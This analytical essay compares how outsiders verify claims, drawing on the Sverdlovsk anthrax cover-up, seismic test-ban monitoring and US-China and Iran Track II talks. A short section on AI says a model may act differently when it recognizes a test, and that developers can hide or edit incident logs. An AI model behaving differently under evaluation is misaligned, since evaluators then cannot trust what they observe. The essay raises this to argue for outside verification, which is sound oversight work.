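Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. In April and May 1979 it killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), 1,400 km east of Moscow. The city had a military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19. Early in 1980 two West German publications reported that a cloud of bacteria from a military site had caused the deaths. If so, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or producing such weapons. The Soviet foreign ministry told the American embassy that people had caught the disease by eating meat from sick animals, but the US government did not accept this.

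Doctors who had treated the victims could not show by describing symptoms whether the victims had eaten or inhaled the bacteria. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson 1988) explains that the same toxin spreads through the body either way. Investigators needed autopsies, or evidence of where the victims had been and what they had eaten.

The CIA asked Meselson for advice in 1980, and he thought the Soviet explanation, tainted meat, was plausible. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls that textbooks gave anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days, yet people in Sverdlovsk had fallen ill over six weeks. That seemed to fit bad meat kept in refrigerators better than a single passing cloud. He had also found that four of the villages where livestock had died lay in a straight line, but he thought a highway might explain that.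 He concluded that someone would have to go to Sverdlovsk.

In 1983 a Soviet official whom Meselson had met through the Pugwash conferences was about to arrange a visit, but the plan collapsed when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. In June 1986 Meselson asked the secretary-general of Pugwash to try again. Two months later the Soviet embassy in Washington invited Meselson to Moscow, though not to Sverdlovsk.

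### What the Soviet doctors offered

Meselson spent three days with four physicians who had worked on the outbreak. The most senior was Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy health minister. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) reports their account. They said that fodder was short after a wet summer, so the authorities let private owners buy feed made from slaughterhouse waste and grain. They said one plant failed to sterilize 29 tons of it, animals caught anthrax, and their owners sold the meat illegally. By their count, 96 people fell ill and 64 of them died.

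The doctors supported this with colour photographs from autopsies, warning leaflets printed during the outbreak, and Burgasov's May 1979 report to his ministry. They also said that laboratory tests had found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the patients. Much of this was genuine. Sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax, and the city had warned people about uninspected meat. But the government would have printed the same leaflets if it had been covering up a laboratory accident.

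Meselson immediately voiced doubts to American diplomats. He told them that the story was coherent but that he could not know whether it was true. If it was false, he said, it was "well-rehearsed", although he did not feel that the doctors were following a script. In *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (1986), the US Embassy in Moscow noted how suddenly the account had appeared. On 21 August, Washington had complained to Moscow about treaty violations, and a conference to review the treaty was due to open on 8 September. The diplomats suspected an effort to "put the Sverdlovsk albatross to rest". When Meselson asked how he could see the suspected laboratory, Burgasov replied that it was outside his jurisdiction but that he would ask.

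In October a group from the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee came to Moscow to discuss biological weapons. Its chairman was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate and president of Rockefeller University. Most of the Soviet delegates were prominent civilian scientists, and they told the Americans privately that their first briefing on Sverdlovsk had been for this meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1986). The Defence Ministry's delegate said nothing. Vladimir Nikiforov, one of Meselson's four physicians, lectured for two hours, then answered questions for two more with his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya.

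On 12 October, Lederberg (1986) wrote that he had "very little doubt" that the two doctors were describing their own experience of an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. Yampolskaya had told him she had no idea the outbreak had political overtones until she heard a colleague brief Meselson that August. On 23 October, in a memo titled *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, Lederberg (1986) called the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and advised Washington to stop citing the epidemic as important evidence of a violation. The copy in Meselson's archive is unsigned, but the copy in Lederberg's own papers has his name at the top.

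The October notes were mainly about the witnesses, and Lederberg may have judged them correctly. But the memo was about the cause of the epidemic, and two doctors who had spent those weeks treating patients could be honest and still wrong about it.

In his notes, Lederberg also suggested visiting Sverdlovsk and interviewing survivors and victims' families, and he wrote that a study of how the disease had spread would be necessary. He never thought the meat explanation cleared the laboratory of suspicion. In November he told the general in charge of the US Army's medical research that there were "ample other reasons" to believe in a Soviet weapons effort. Although he was wrong about the outbreak, the Soviet Union did have a weapons programme, which PBS reports it kept running throughout the dispute.

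In August the Soviet epidemiologist had said that no two cases occurred in the same household, but in October Nikiforov recalled perhaps ten families with more than one. A colleague at the National Academy of Sciences pointed out the contradiction to Lederberg in a note the day after his memo. It mattered because families share meals, so a meat-borne epidemic with no two cases in one home would be strange. The Academy's summary of the meeting listed the family cases as new information and did not mention the conflict with the earlier account. Nobody could ask the epidemiologist about it because he had died in the meantime.

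In April 1988 Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third Soviet doctor presented their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge to more than 200 American specialists. Meselson, who had arranged the tour, then wrote that their account was "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He called for a review of the American position and for opening the military laboratory to foreign scientists. President Reagan had told Congress in December 1987 that the Soviet account did not fit the information his government had.

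Meselson now says that readers mistook his report of what the Russians told him for his own belief. He was cautious in private that January, when he told diplomats that the Soviet account was plausible but that whether it was truthful was another question, according to the US Embassy in Moscow's *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident* (1988). But his published article went further than his recollection suggests. In it he wrote that more Soviet documentation could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence".

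### How investigators settled it

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992, when he was president of Russia, a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt. Yeltsin's admission was stronger evidence than the denials, because governments rarely admit to accidents that did not happen, but he was only relaying what the KGB had told him.

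A team led by Meselson visited the city that June and again in August 1993. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used other sources, which *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes. They had a list of 68 dead, which the government had drawn up from KGB records to compensate families. They also copied names from gravestones and used pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their relatives. The team assembled data on 77 patients from these sources and reconstructed the release in four steps.

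1. Five victims who lived and worked in other parts of the city had attended classes for military reservists at an army base beside Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. They had therefore probably caught the disease during the day that week.
2. The team mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime that week. Sixty of them worked or lived in a narrow zone about 4 km long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city.
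3. Six villages where livestock had died lay further along the same line, the most distant about 50 km from the laboratory.
4. The city's airport had reported the wind every three hours. Between the start of the reservists' classes and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2% of reports.

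The pathologists' findings also showed that the dead had inhaled the spores. The last patient fell ill in mid-May, so a single cloud had made people sick over nearly six weeks. In 1980, that pattern had led Meselson to doubt that a cloud was the cause.

Some of the decisive evidence had been in the West for years. The line of villages was in a Soviet journal, the wind reports came from an archive in Colorado, and the Soviet doctors had told Meselson that about 30% of the victims worked at one ceramics factory. They said this was because the factory had sold infected meat to its workers. The later map showed the factory inside the narrow zone. Outsiders still didn't know where the other victims had been, and they could find out only by going door to door in Sverdlovsk.

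### Whether the contacts helped

Yampolskaya, who had helped brief the Americans on the meat story in 1986, was one of the seven scientists who signed the 1994 study. In a letter from when the team was writing the study, Meselson mentions returning a set of slides to "young Nikiforov", apparently the doctor's son. Earlier exchanges also helped Meselson get invited to Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin had ordered his adviser on ecology and health, Alexei Yablokov, to investigate the outbreak. Meselson had once looked after Yablokov when a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons laboratory, and had taken him out for crabs and jazz. Yablokov said Meselson could come if someone in the city invited him. A physicist in Sverdlovsk arranged the invitation. Meselson had found him through an American who had worked there in 1979 on an exchange between the two academies.

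But none of these friendships got Meselson to Sverdlovsk while the Soviet Union existed, though he asked in 1983, 1986 and 1988. The change of government brought him the invitation and the list of the dead, which a member of parliament from the area obtained after writing to Yeltsin about pensions for the victims' families. As with Zhou Peiyuan and Pugwash, personal ties were of little use until the politics changed.

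The contacts also did harm, because the American scientists had lent credibility to a false account. The US government never adopted it, so the harm was mainly to their own credibility. On 15 June 1992 John Steinbruner, who had been in Lederberg's delegation, warned him that a journalist was about to accuse the Soviet doctors of deliberate misrepresentation and would probably be harsh on their American hosts too. Steinbruner (1992) wondered whether the account had been "accurate but incomplete" or directly misleading. It was wrong about the cause, but it remains uncertain which of the doctors knew. Meselson suspects that the lie began with the officers at Compound 19, who were unlikely to have told Moscow that they had just killed dozens of people. If he is right, some of the officials who repeated the story may have believed it.

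### The seismic stations

When Gorbachev halted nuclear tests in July 1985, the Reagan administration answered that nobody could verify the halt. That October Velikhov, Gorbachev's adviser, suggested to von Hippel that a private group might be able to verify it, even for small explosions. A workshop in Moscow the following May brought together three possible partners. One was a senior seismologist from the US Geological Survey, but Washington was unlikely to let the agency take part. Another was an international group of parliamentarians, which would proceed only if the United States also stopped testing. The third, an American environmental organization called the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near each side's test site.

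Within two months the NRDC's seismologists were working in Kazakhstan, at the first of three stations there. They began with portable seismometers on the surface and later installed permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, where wind and traffic disturb the readings less. Seismometers record ground movement, including the waves from an underground nuclear explosion. If a station would have detected a blast of a given size but recorded none, that is evidence that no such blast took place.

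Distant stations could already do much of this. von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from an American and Norwegian array of seismometers, made on 14 September 1979, when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near the Aleutian Islands while the Soviet Union set off 500 tons of chemical explosive at the Kazakh test site, 4,000 km from the array. In the slower vibrations, about one to three per second, only the earthquake is visible. In the faster ones, about three to five per second, the earthquake is much weaker and the explosion stands out. The blast was detectable despite the distant earthquake, though it had only about a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

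The stations in Kazakhstan could pick up smaller explosions than an array thousands of kilometres away. They also showed that a government that had always refused inspectors would let foreigners bring their own instruments to a secret site. Congressman Edward Markey soon displayed the first recording in the House of Representatives.

The Reagan administration also wanted to test warheads for new missiles, a reason for testing that seismic monitoring could not address. The 1992 law that restricted American testing still allowed up to 15 tests if weapons needed them for safety or reliability. In 1993, after meeting with the heads of the weapons laboratories, the energy secretary decided that none did. According to von Hippel, who had worked to bring the stations about, they removed the objection about verification. Overcoming the other objections took a new Congress, a new administration and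 the end of the Cold War.

Velikhov arranged other checks in the same way. In 1987 he invited the NRDC to bring congressmen and journalists to a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Pentagon said broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The radar did break the treaty, which required such radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, and the next year the Soviet government offered to dismantle it. In 1989, after an initial refusal, he got Americans into a laser site at Sary Shagan that the Pentagon had described as a missile defence installation. They found lasers of about 100 watts and 20 kilowatts, while the United States was testing one of a megawatt. An American weapons expert who saw the photographs called the lasers "toys". The visits embarrassed the Soviet government in one case and the Pentagon in the other. Because the hosts could not be sure in advance that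 a visit would help them, the results were useful evidence.

### How much each kind of evidence should change a listener's mind

Take a listener who thinks, before the doctors speak, that infected meat and a laboratory leak are equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government telling the truth would offer a coherent, documented story with a probability of 0.95, and that a government hiding a leak would offer one with a probability of 0.80. By Bayes' rule, the listener's confidence in the meat explanation rises to

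0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

The figure for the deceiver is high because the Soviet authorities had seven years to prepare, real dead livestock to build on, and doctors who may have believed every word. Now suppose the evidence is something that an honest government would again produce with a probability of 0.95, but that a deceiver could produce with a probability of only 0.05. Confidence then rises to

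0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

A quiet recording from a seismometer the visitors installed themselves comes close to this, at least for explosions large enough for it to detect.

Nikiforov spoke at all three meetings, in August 1986, October 1986 and April 1988, and the other speakers came from the same team. The second and third meetings therefore added almost nothing except a chance to catch contradictions. If the three had been independent sources, each with the odds above, confidence would have reached 63%.

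Refusals count as evidence too. Suppose an honest government would keep foreigners out of a military laboratory half the time, since it may have other secrets there, and a deceiver would do so 95% of the time. A listener who hears the coherent story and then cannot visit the laboratory should end up at

(0.95 × 0.50) ÷ (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 38%

This is lower than it was before anyone spoke. In practice the refusal was polite and slow. In 1988 a Soviet officer told Meselson that the authorities would have to consider any visit on the basis of reciprocity, a reasonable condition. A refusal like this was easy to overlook, and Lederberg did not weigh it in his memo.

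In the Sverdlovsk case, the speakers' sincerity hardly changed these probabilities. Yampolskaya seems to have been sincere in 1986, but her account was still false. The seismometers would have recorded the same ground motion even if Velikhov had been a cynic. For a listener trying to find out what happened, a claim that outsiders can check is therefore more useful than a claim from someone they have good reason to like.

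At the October 1986 meeting Evgeny Sverdlov, the biochemist who led the Soviet delegation, argued for personal contact instead. He said that if he were often in touch with his American colleague Alexander Rich, he could discount any rumour that Rich was developing biological weapons. This is a fair point, but the Soviet scientists in the room did not work at Compound 19, the laboratory in dispute, and most had only just learned about the outbreak. Lederberg was probably right that nearly all of them detested biological warfare. Even if he had known them well, he would have learned about their own laboratories but nothing about Compound 19.

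One weakness of this principle is that the easily checked claims may not be the important ones. Lederberg had a point when he considered the epidemic secondary to the question of what the laboratory was doing. A government can also be open about one thing and deceitful about another. The Soviet Union let foreign seismologists into Kazakhstan in July 1986 and gave Meselson the false meat story in August. Lederberg attributed the new account partly to a more open Soviet policy on disasters since Chernobyl that April. The policy was real, but it was no reason to believe the meat story.

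### Claims about AI models and incidents

Claims about AI are harder to check than claims about nuclear tests, and more like claims about biological weapons. Lederberg told the Soviet delegates in 1986 that forbidden work on diseases was hard to define because vaccine research uses the same tools, that the plants could be small, that the science was moving quickly, and that a country could convert civilian industry to weapons at short notice. Much the same is true of advanced AI, except that training the largest models takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a finished model fits on a few disks, and copying or misusing it may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

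| What an expert might claim | What outsiders could check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with weapons | Test it themselves | The developer may use another version in practice, or the model may act differently when it recognizes a test |
| An incident was an accident, and the fault is gone | Compare the developer's logs with the records of those affected; try to reproduce the failure | Logs that the developer left out; incidents that affected nobody outside |
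| Nobody there is training a larger model | Chip purchases, power use, visits to data centres | Training spread over many sites, or methods that need less hardware |
| The armed forces will not use the model in a certain way | Very little beforehand | Orders, plans and later changes of mind |

Testing a model is the closest equivalent to installing one's own seismometer. It is easiest when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then run it without permission. Several leading Chinese developers do this, while the leading American ones mostly keep their best models closed. Foreigners therefore have to take more on trust from an American expert who vouches for a closed model than from a Chinese expert who describes an open one.

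Testing an open model shows how that model behaves, but not what else the developer has built, just as the seismic stations in Kazakhstan could not show what the Soviet Union was designing.

An account of an AI incident is more like the doctors' account of the outbreak. The people who know most work for the organization at fault, and they choose what to show. In Sverdlovsk the KGB could take the hospital records, but it couldn't reach or didn't notice the wind data, the graves and the preserved tissue. Scientists could still study the bacteria decades later, as in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. An AI system that attacks another company's computers also leaves evidence with the victim. If it misbehaves only inside its developer's network, the logs may be the only evidence, and the developer can delete or edit them.

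A developer can make later edits to its logs detectable by publishing a digital fingerprint of them on the day of the incident, since changing even one character changes the fingerprint. This helps against a cover story that takes shape over several years, as the one about the meat probably did, but not if the logs were incomplete or false on the first day.

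## Recent unofficial talks with China and Iran

Both supporters and critics of unofficial talks cite cases in which state-linked experts took part. Supporters count as successes a long nuclear dialogue with China, a 2026 statement on biosecurity, and a 2015 agreement on hacking, which, like an AI incident, is hard for outsiders to investigate. The American and Chinese presidents announced the hacking agreement after experts from both countries had discussed the subject for years in unofficial meetings. Critics point to a Chinese forum that, by one account, intelligence officers ran, and to a network of Iran experts that the Iranian foreign ministry helped set up in 2014.

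### The cyber talks and the 2015 agreement

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, began the cyber talks in 2009 with the Beijing-based China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Segal, who took part, writes in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (2017) that officials from both countries attended alongside academics and think-tank analysts. By January 2017 the series had reached its tenth round (CFR, *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue*, 2017).

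CICIR presents itself as a research institute, but years before the talks began, China specialists had described it as part of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the intelligence agency that Joske writes about. The Americans who ran the talks could therefore have known whom they were dealing with, though people who read about the meetings in a newspaper probably would not have known.

In 2012 the participants were discussing limits on online attacks, better communication in a crisis, and attacks by third parties. Lemos (2012), in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*, noted that they had no agreement on limiting espionage. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that they had agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover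 spying for national security.

How much the unofficial talks contributed to the pledge is disputed. They kept experts and some officials in contact after May 2014, when the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and Beijing suspended the official working group on the subject. But the talks had gone on for six years, and Beijing moved only after American newspapers reported in August 2015 that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Within two weeks Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington to negotiate. The talks may have made the pledge easier to write, since people on both sides already knew the arguments, but the threat of sanctions better explains why Xi wanted a pledge at that point.

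The pledge didn't hold. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that it was short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on what a government intended to do with the stolen material, and neither side trusts the other to judge that. The security company FireEye recorded a steep fall in Chinese break-ins, but dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies that had continued into that year. It said they had worked with a regional office of the MSS.

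The Americans had spent nine years meeting an institute that belonged to the same ministry as some of the hackers. It is hard to imagine a more direct route to the people responsible, but the meetings did not stop them. CICIR's scholars may not have had any say in the ministry's operations, or even known about them. The Americans do not seem to have been fooled, since their government went on to bring charges, but the case does little to show that access is useful.

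European governments have also kept meeting CICIR openly. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) hosted the ninth round of a similar series with CICIR in October 2021, supported by the German foreign ministry. In November 2025, Wang spoke for the Chinese foreign ministry at a meeting that CICIR had arranged with a Geneva institute (*Opening Remarks by Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs*, 2025).

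### The US–China nuclear dialogue

The United States wanted official talks with China about nuclear weapons and could not get them, so in 2004 it began paying for unofficial ones. Americans and Chinese met regularly until 2019, usually in Beijing or Hawaii. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reviews the whole series.

In the unofficial US-China nuclear talks, both sides were linked to their governments, and both knew this. One Chinese host, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, had ties to the army, and the other, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), had ties to the foreign ministry (see also Santoro 2022, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*). Almost all the money came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore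 nuclear weapons laboratory, lists four American institutions that the agency enlisted over the years to convene talks.

Serving officials and officers from both countries attended in a personal capacity. The American organizers consulted the State and Defense departments beforehand about timing, content and the messages the government wanted to convey, and briefed them afterwards. A Chinese participant could reasonably have assumed that the Americans had government directives.

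In the first rounds, the Chinese participants read stiff prepared points, especially on Taiwan. After three to five years, they were willing to tell the Americans that officials in Beijing were reviewing or arguing about a subject. From the late 2000s, they sometimes disagreed with one another in front of their hosts. They spoke more freely in small groups and in table-top exercises, where each side had to act out its moves in a crisis.

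Officers from the Chinese missile force did not attend at first. Later they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Eventually they took seats at the table, and some presented papers on how their forces operate. As with the Soviet group at Pugwash, tight control seems to have loosened after several years, though in both cases the evidence comes largely from people who wanted the meetings to continue.

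The two sides also needed four or five years to agree on what their basic terms meant. The Chinese associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they were alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side would gain by using nuclear weapons or racing to build more. The Chinese took it to mean the world's distribution of power, and suspected that anyone who wanted to keep it stable wanted to hold China down.

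The Americans shared more information than they received. Santoro and Gromoll write that the missile defence discussion was "more of a US monologue than a dialogue", with the Chinese asking for technical details and deflecting questions about their own programme. But most of what the Americans shared was already public, while China publishes almost nothing about its nuclear forces, so what the Americans learned was rarer. The Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that organized most of the rounds, considers the series a gain for both countries, but it is not neutral. Santoro works there and helped to organize the meetings, Gromoll is a retired State Department official who attended many of them, and the same Pentagon agency sponsored their review.

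There is some evidence on whether either side changed its mind. In nearly every session the Chinese asked the Americans to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country would live with the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Senior Americans agreed that this was already an "objective fact", but said no president could tell that to Congress or to allies such as Japan that rely on American protection, and the United States never made the pledge.

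The Chinese participants became slightly more open to inspections. They had defended secrecy by arguing that, because China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, its missiles must be able to survive an attack, and they are more likely to survive if the attacker does not know how many there are. One participant compared American requests for openness to a guest asking to see the bedroom. In later years, several said China might accept inspections under a narrow agreement that included Russia. Santoro and Gromoll think American arguments may have contributed to this shift, but no agreement followed.

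Later evidence has cast doubt on one assurance from Chinese participants, who said that Beijing did not and would not seek as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and that American fears of a sprint to parity were unfounded. In 2021 independent analysts using satellite images found more than 200 new missile silos under construction, and Kimmel now writes that China "appears to be racing for nuclear parity". The participants may have believed what they said. They also said that China could deploy a larger and more varied force if it had to, and could afford an arms race. An American who reported only the assurance would have misled Washington, even if no one had lied.

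The Americans mainly wanted the series to lead to official talks, and it failed to do so. The two presidents agreed on such talks in 2006, but nothing came of it. The two militaries met once in Washington in 2008, according to China-US Focus, before China ended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2010 Washington offered to brief China on its new nuclear policy, but only through official channels, and Beijing declined, presumably because it could learn as much elsewhere. After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks. Several were still arguing for them in the mid-2010s, and one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us".

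These people had ties to the army and the foreign ministry. They had come to support an American proposal, as the access view predicts, but that view does not predict that their leaders would ignore them. Evangelista's paradox only partly explains this. The Chinese state was centralized enough to carry out a new idea, but its leaders were not looking for one.

The Chinese side then began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going well. The Americans answered that this reasoning put the unofficial talks at risk. The Chinese said they were not ready to host the round planned for autumn 2018. In May 2019 no missile force officers came to Hawaii, possibly because of American sanctions or immigration problems. The Americans suspended the series. Santoro has since advised that unofficial nuclear talks should be neither sideshows to official ones nor substitutes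 for them.

CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, supports a newer series of security talks in Beijing, whose American guests have included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. CUSEF's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first chief executive under Chinese rule and later held a senior post in Beijing's main political advisory body. Judged by its backers, this series looks about as Chinese as the earlier one looked American.

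### The 2026 biosecurity statement

CACDA, which co-hosted the nuclear dialogue, has since held Track II talks on biosecurity with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. In February 2026 the two organizations published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (NTI, 2026). Two of its seven points are fairly specific. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check both the sequence and the customer. Governments would also develop rules against "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which immune systems might not recognize. Both organizations say nobody should ever create one.

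Outsiders could check some of this. Laws on DNA orders are public, and a researcher can test a supplier by placing an order it should refuse. But the wording gives each government a way out, because screening should be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices".

The statement is about "non-state actors", such as terrorists. It does not mention government weapons programmes, which were the subject of the Soviet doctors' story about infected meat. Leaving them out probably made agreement possible, but it also means the statement does not help with the issue on which the two governments trust each other least.

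Two people signed, CACDA's secretary-general and a vice president of the American organization, and neither could commit a government. The text lists their titles but omits CACDA's tie to the foreign ministry. People in the field know about the tie, and it gives the signature some of its value, because an association so close to the ministry is unlikely to sign something the ministry opposes. The Americans would have learned more about what Chinese scientists think, but less about what Beijing would tolerate, if an independent Chinese biologist had signed instead.

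It is too early to say whether either government will act. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in AI safety talks to rate twelve topics for official US–China talks on AI. Biological and chemical threats ranked near the top on combined value and feasibility. But the former officials saw a better-than-even chance of productive talks on only two topics, nuclear risk and repairing flaws in open-source software.

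### The China Reform Forum and "peaceful rise"

Foreigners who dealt with the China Reform Forum in the late 1990s and 2000s knew it had ties to the Communist Party. Its chairman, Zheng Bijian, had been a senior leader of the Central Party School, which trains high officials. The RAND Corporation held joint conferences with the forum. Joske argues in *Spies and Lies* that officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) secretly ran it. He works mostly from Chinese-language publications, and the ministry has never confirmed his claim. If he is right, the foreigners knew about the party ties but did not know they were dealing with an intelligence service.

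Zheng led a forum delegation to the United States in December 2002. The following November, at a conference on the Chinese island of Hainan, he presented the idea of China's "peaceful rise", and in 2005 he explained it to American readers in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that China would become powerful through trade and would not fight its way up as Germany and Japan had tried to do.

Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, was the sort of person such an operation would want to reach. In a speech in September 2005 he praised Zheng as a thoughtful adviser to China's leaders and said the two had talked for many hours. He also said that many countries hoped for a peaceful rise but "none will bet their future on it." He had evidently listened to Zheng and kept his doubts, which fits Ku's view that the MSS did not change American policy much. But his public endorsement of Zheng was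 useful to whoever ran the forum.

The phrase was also disputed in Beijing. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, adopted it in December 2003, but within months officials were replacing it with "peaceful development". Some critics worried that the original phrase would weaken China's threats against Taiwan. A foreigner who treated Zheng as a guide to settled policy would have been mistaken even if no intelligence officer had been involved.

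### The Iran Experts Initiative

In March 2014, during Iran's nuclear negotiations with six powers, an Iranian diplomat in Berlin named Saeed Khatibzadeh wrote to colleagues about a network he called the Iran Experts Initiative. He described its core as "6-10 distinguished second-generation Iranians" at leading think tanks and universities in Europe and the United States. His partner in Tehran was Mostafa Zahrani, who ran the foreign ministry's Institute for Political and International Studies (IPIS). Iran International, a Persian-language news channel in London, later received thousands of Zahrani's emails and shared them with the American news site Semafor. In September 2023, Iran International published *Inside Tehran's Soft War* and Semafor published *Inside Iran's influence operation*.

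Khatibzadeh's first list had 21 names, which he and his colleagues cut to about ten. Eight analysts came to the first meeting on 14 May 2014, in the Vienna hotel where the nuclear negotiators were also meeting. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif complained there that Iran had nobody like Robert Einhorn, a former US official who was good at explaining the American position to think tanks.

Three of the experts appear in the most awkward emails:

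- Adnan Tabatabai, who co-founded a small German think tank, offered Zarif an essay that the group would draft, the ministry would revise, and a former official could sign. Zarif accepted and suggested using various names. Nobody has shown that any such article appeared, and Tabatabai says that the emails are fake.
- Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, an organization that works to prevent wars, sent Zahrani an article for comment 12 days before he published it. That October he wrote to Zarif that out of "national and patriotic duty" he had helped by proposing a publicity campaign and assisting Zarif's team with reports.
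- Ariane Tabatabai, an academic who is not related to Adnan, asked Zahrani whether to accept invitations to Saudi Arabia and to a workshop in Israel. He favoured the first and advised against the second.

Their employers answered that the network was an informal way to meet officials who were hard to reach. The Crisis Group said that no government cleared its work, although its staff show relevant passages to people involved in a conflict. The European Council on Foreign Relations, whose analyst Ellie Geranmayeh had taken part, understood that a European government backed the network.

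The Nation's *Disinformation and Deception in Tehran and Washington* gives the experts' side more fully. They said they had pooled their efforts to get interviews with Iranian negotiators, and they pointed to articles in which they had criticized Iran. An Israeli scholar told the magazine that Ariane Tabatabai did go to Jerusalem in 2018, at Israeli invitation, to study documents on Iran's nuclear work. Flattering officials is also a normal way to get interviews, which helps explain the tone of the emails but is a weaker explanation for the offers to ghostwrite or to help with a minister's reports. Those offers look like help for one side in a negotiation, even if the people who made them thought a deal would prevent a war.

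The emails are imperfect evidence. Iran International commissioned a study of the email headers and reported that they were genuine, but experts told The Nation that a skilled hacker can alter such data. The channel's own independence was also open to question by the standard it applied to the analysts. It opposes the Iranian government, and in 2018 the Guardian reported that it had hidden funding linked to Saudi Arabia, Iran's main regional rival. The channel denied the report.

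Khatibzadeh also had a motive to exaggerate. After the negotiators reached an outline deal in April 2015, he sent Zahrani ten documents listing what each member had published or said in the media that week, as proof of the network's value. Topchiev's reports to the Soviet Academy had the same flaw. An official who wants credit at home will describe independent people as his tools. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, even Bret Stephens, a New York Times columnist who praised the reporting, saw no smoking gun in it.

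The most thorough check took place in Sweden. Rouzbeh Parsi, a historian on Khatibzadeh's list, had since become head of the Middle East programme at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. In 2025 the institute published an inquiry (Utrikespolitiska institutet, 2025) by a lawyer, Biörn Riese, and a former ambassador, Staffan Carlsson, who had interviewed more than 60 people. They confirmed that the network existed and that it met Iran's negotiators during the talks. They concluded that Tehran wanted to gain respected contacts who favoured a deal and could present Iran's view of it in the West. They found no support for the claim that Iran had hired, directed or paid Parsi, and believed, as did many of his critics, that he was expressing his own opinions.

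Both findings can be true. Khatibzadeh's project was still influence work, because readers of the members' articles did not know that a ministry had assembled the group and was counting their publications. The project recruited people who already agreed, so it did not need to give them orders, and their articles are weak evidence that Iran changed anyone's mind. The investigators note that Sweden, the EU and the United States made many of the same judgments in those years, including that the West should negotiate and ease sanctions in return for limits on the nuclear programme.

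The network's funding revealed little. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green Party, paid $15,000 towards its costs in 2014 and 2015, through an association that Parsi had founded. The British foreign ministry gave the association £54,875 for later meetings with Iranian officials, from 2017 to 2020. Nobody disputed that Iran had paid for meeting rooms, and the investigators found no other significant Iranian funding. Parsi had said publicly that Britain funded him in 2014 and 2015, which the investigators called misleading. The British government told Iran International that it had no record of paying for the initiative. The investigators considered this formally correct, since the British money went to the association and came later.

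### What happened to the people named

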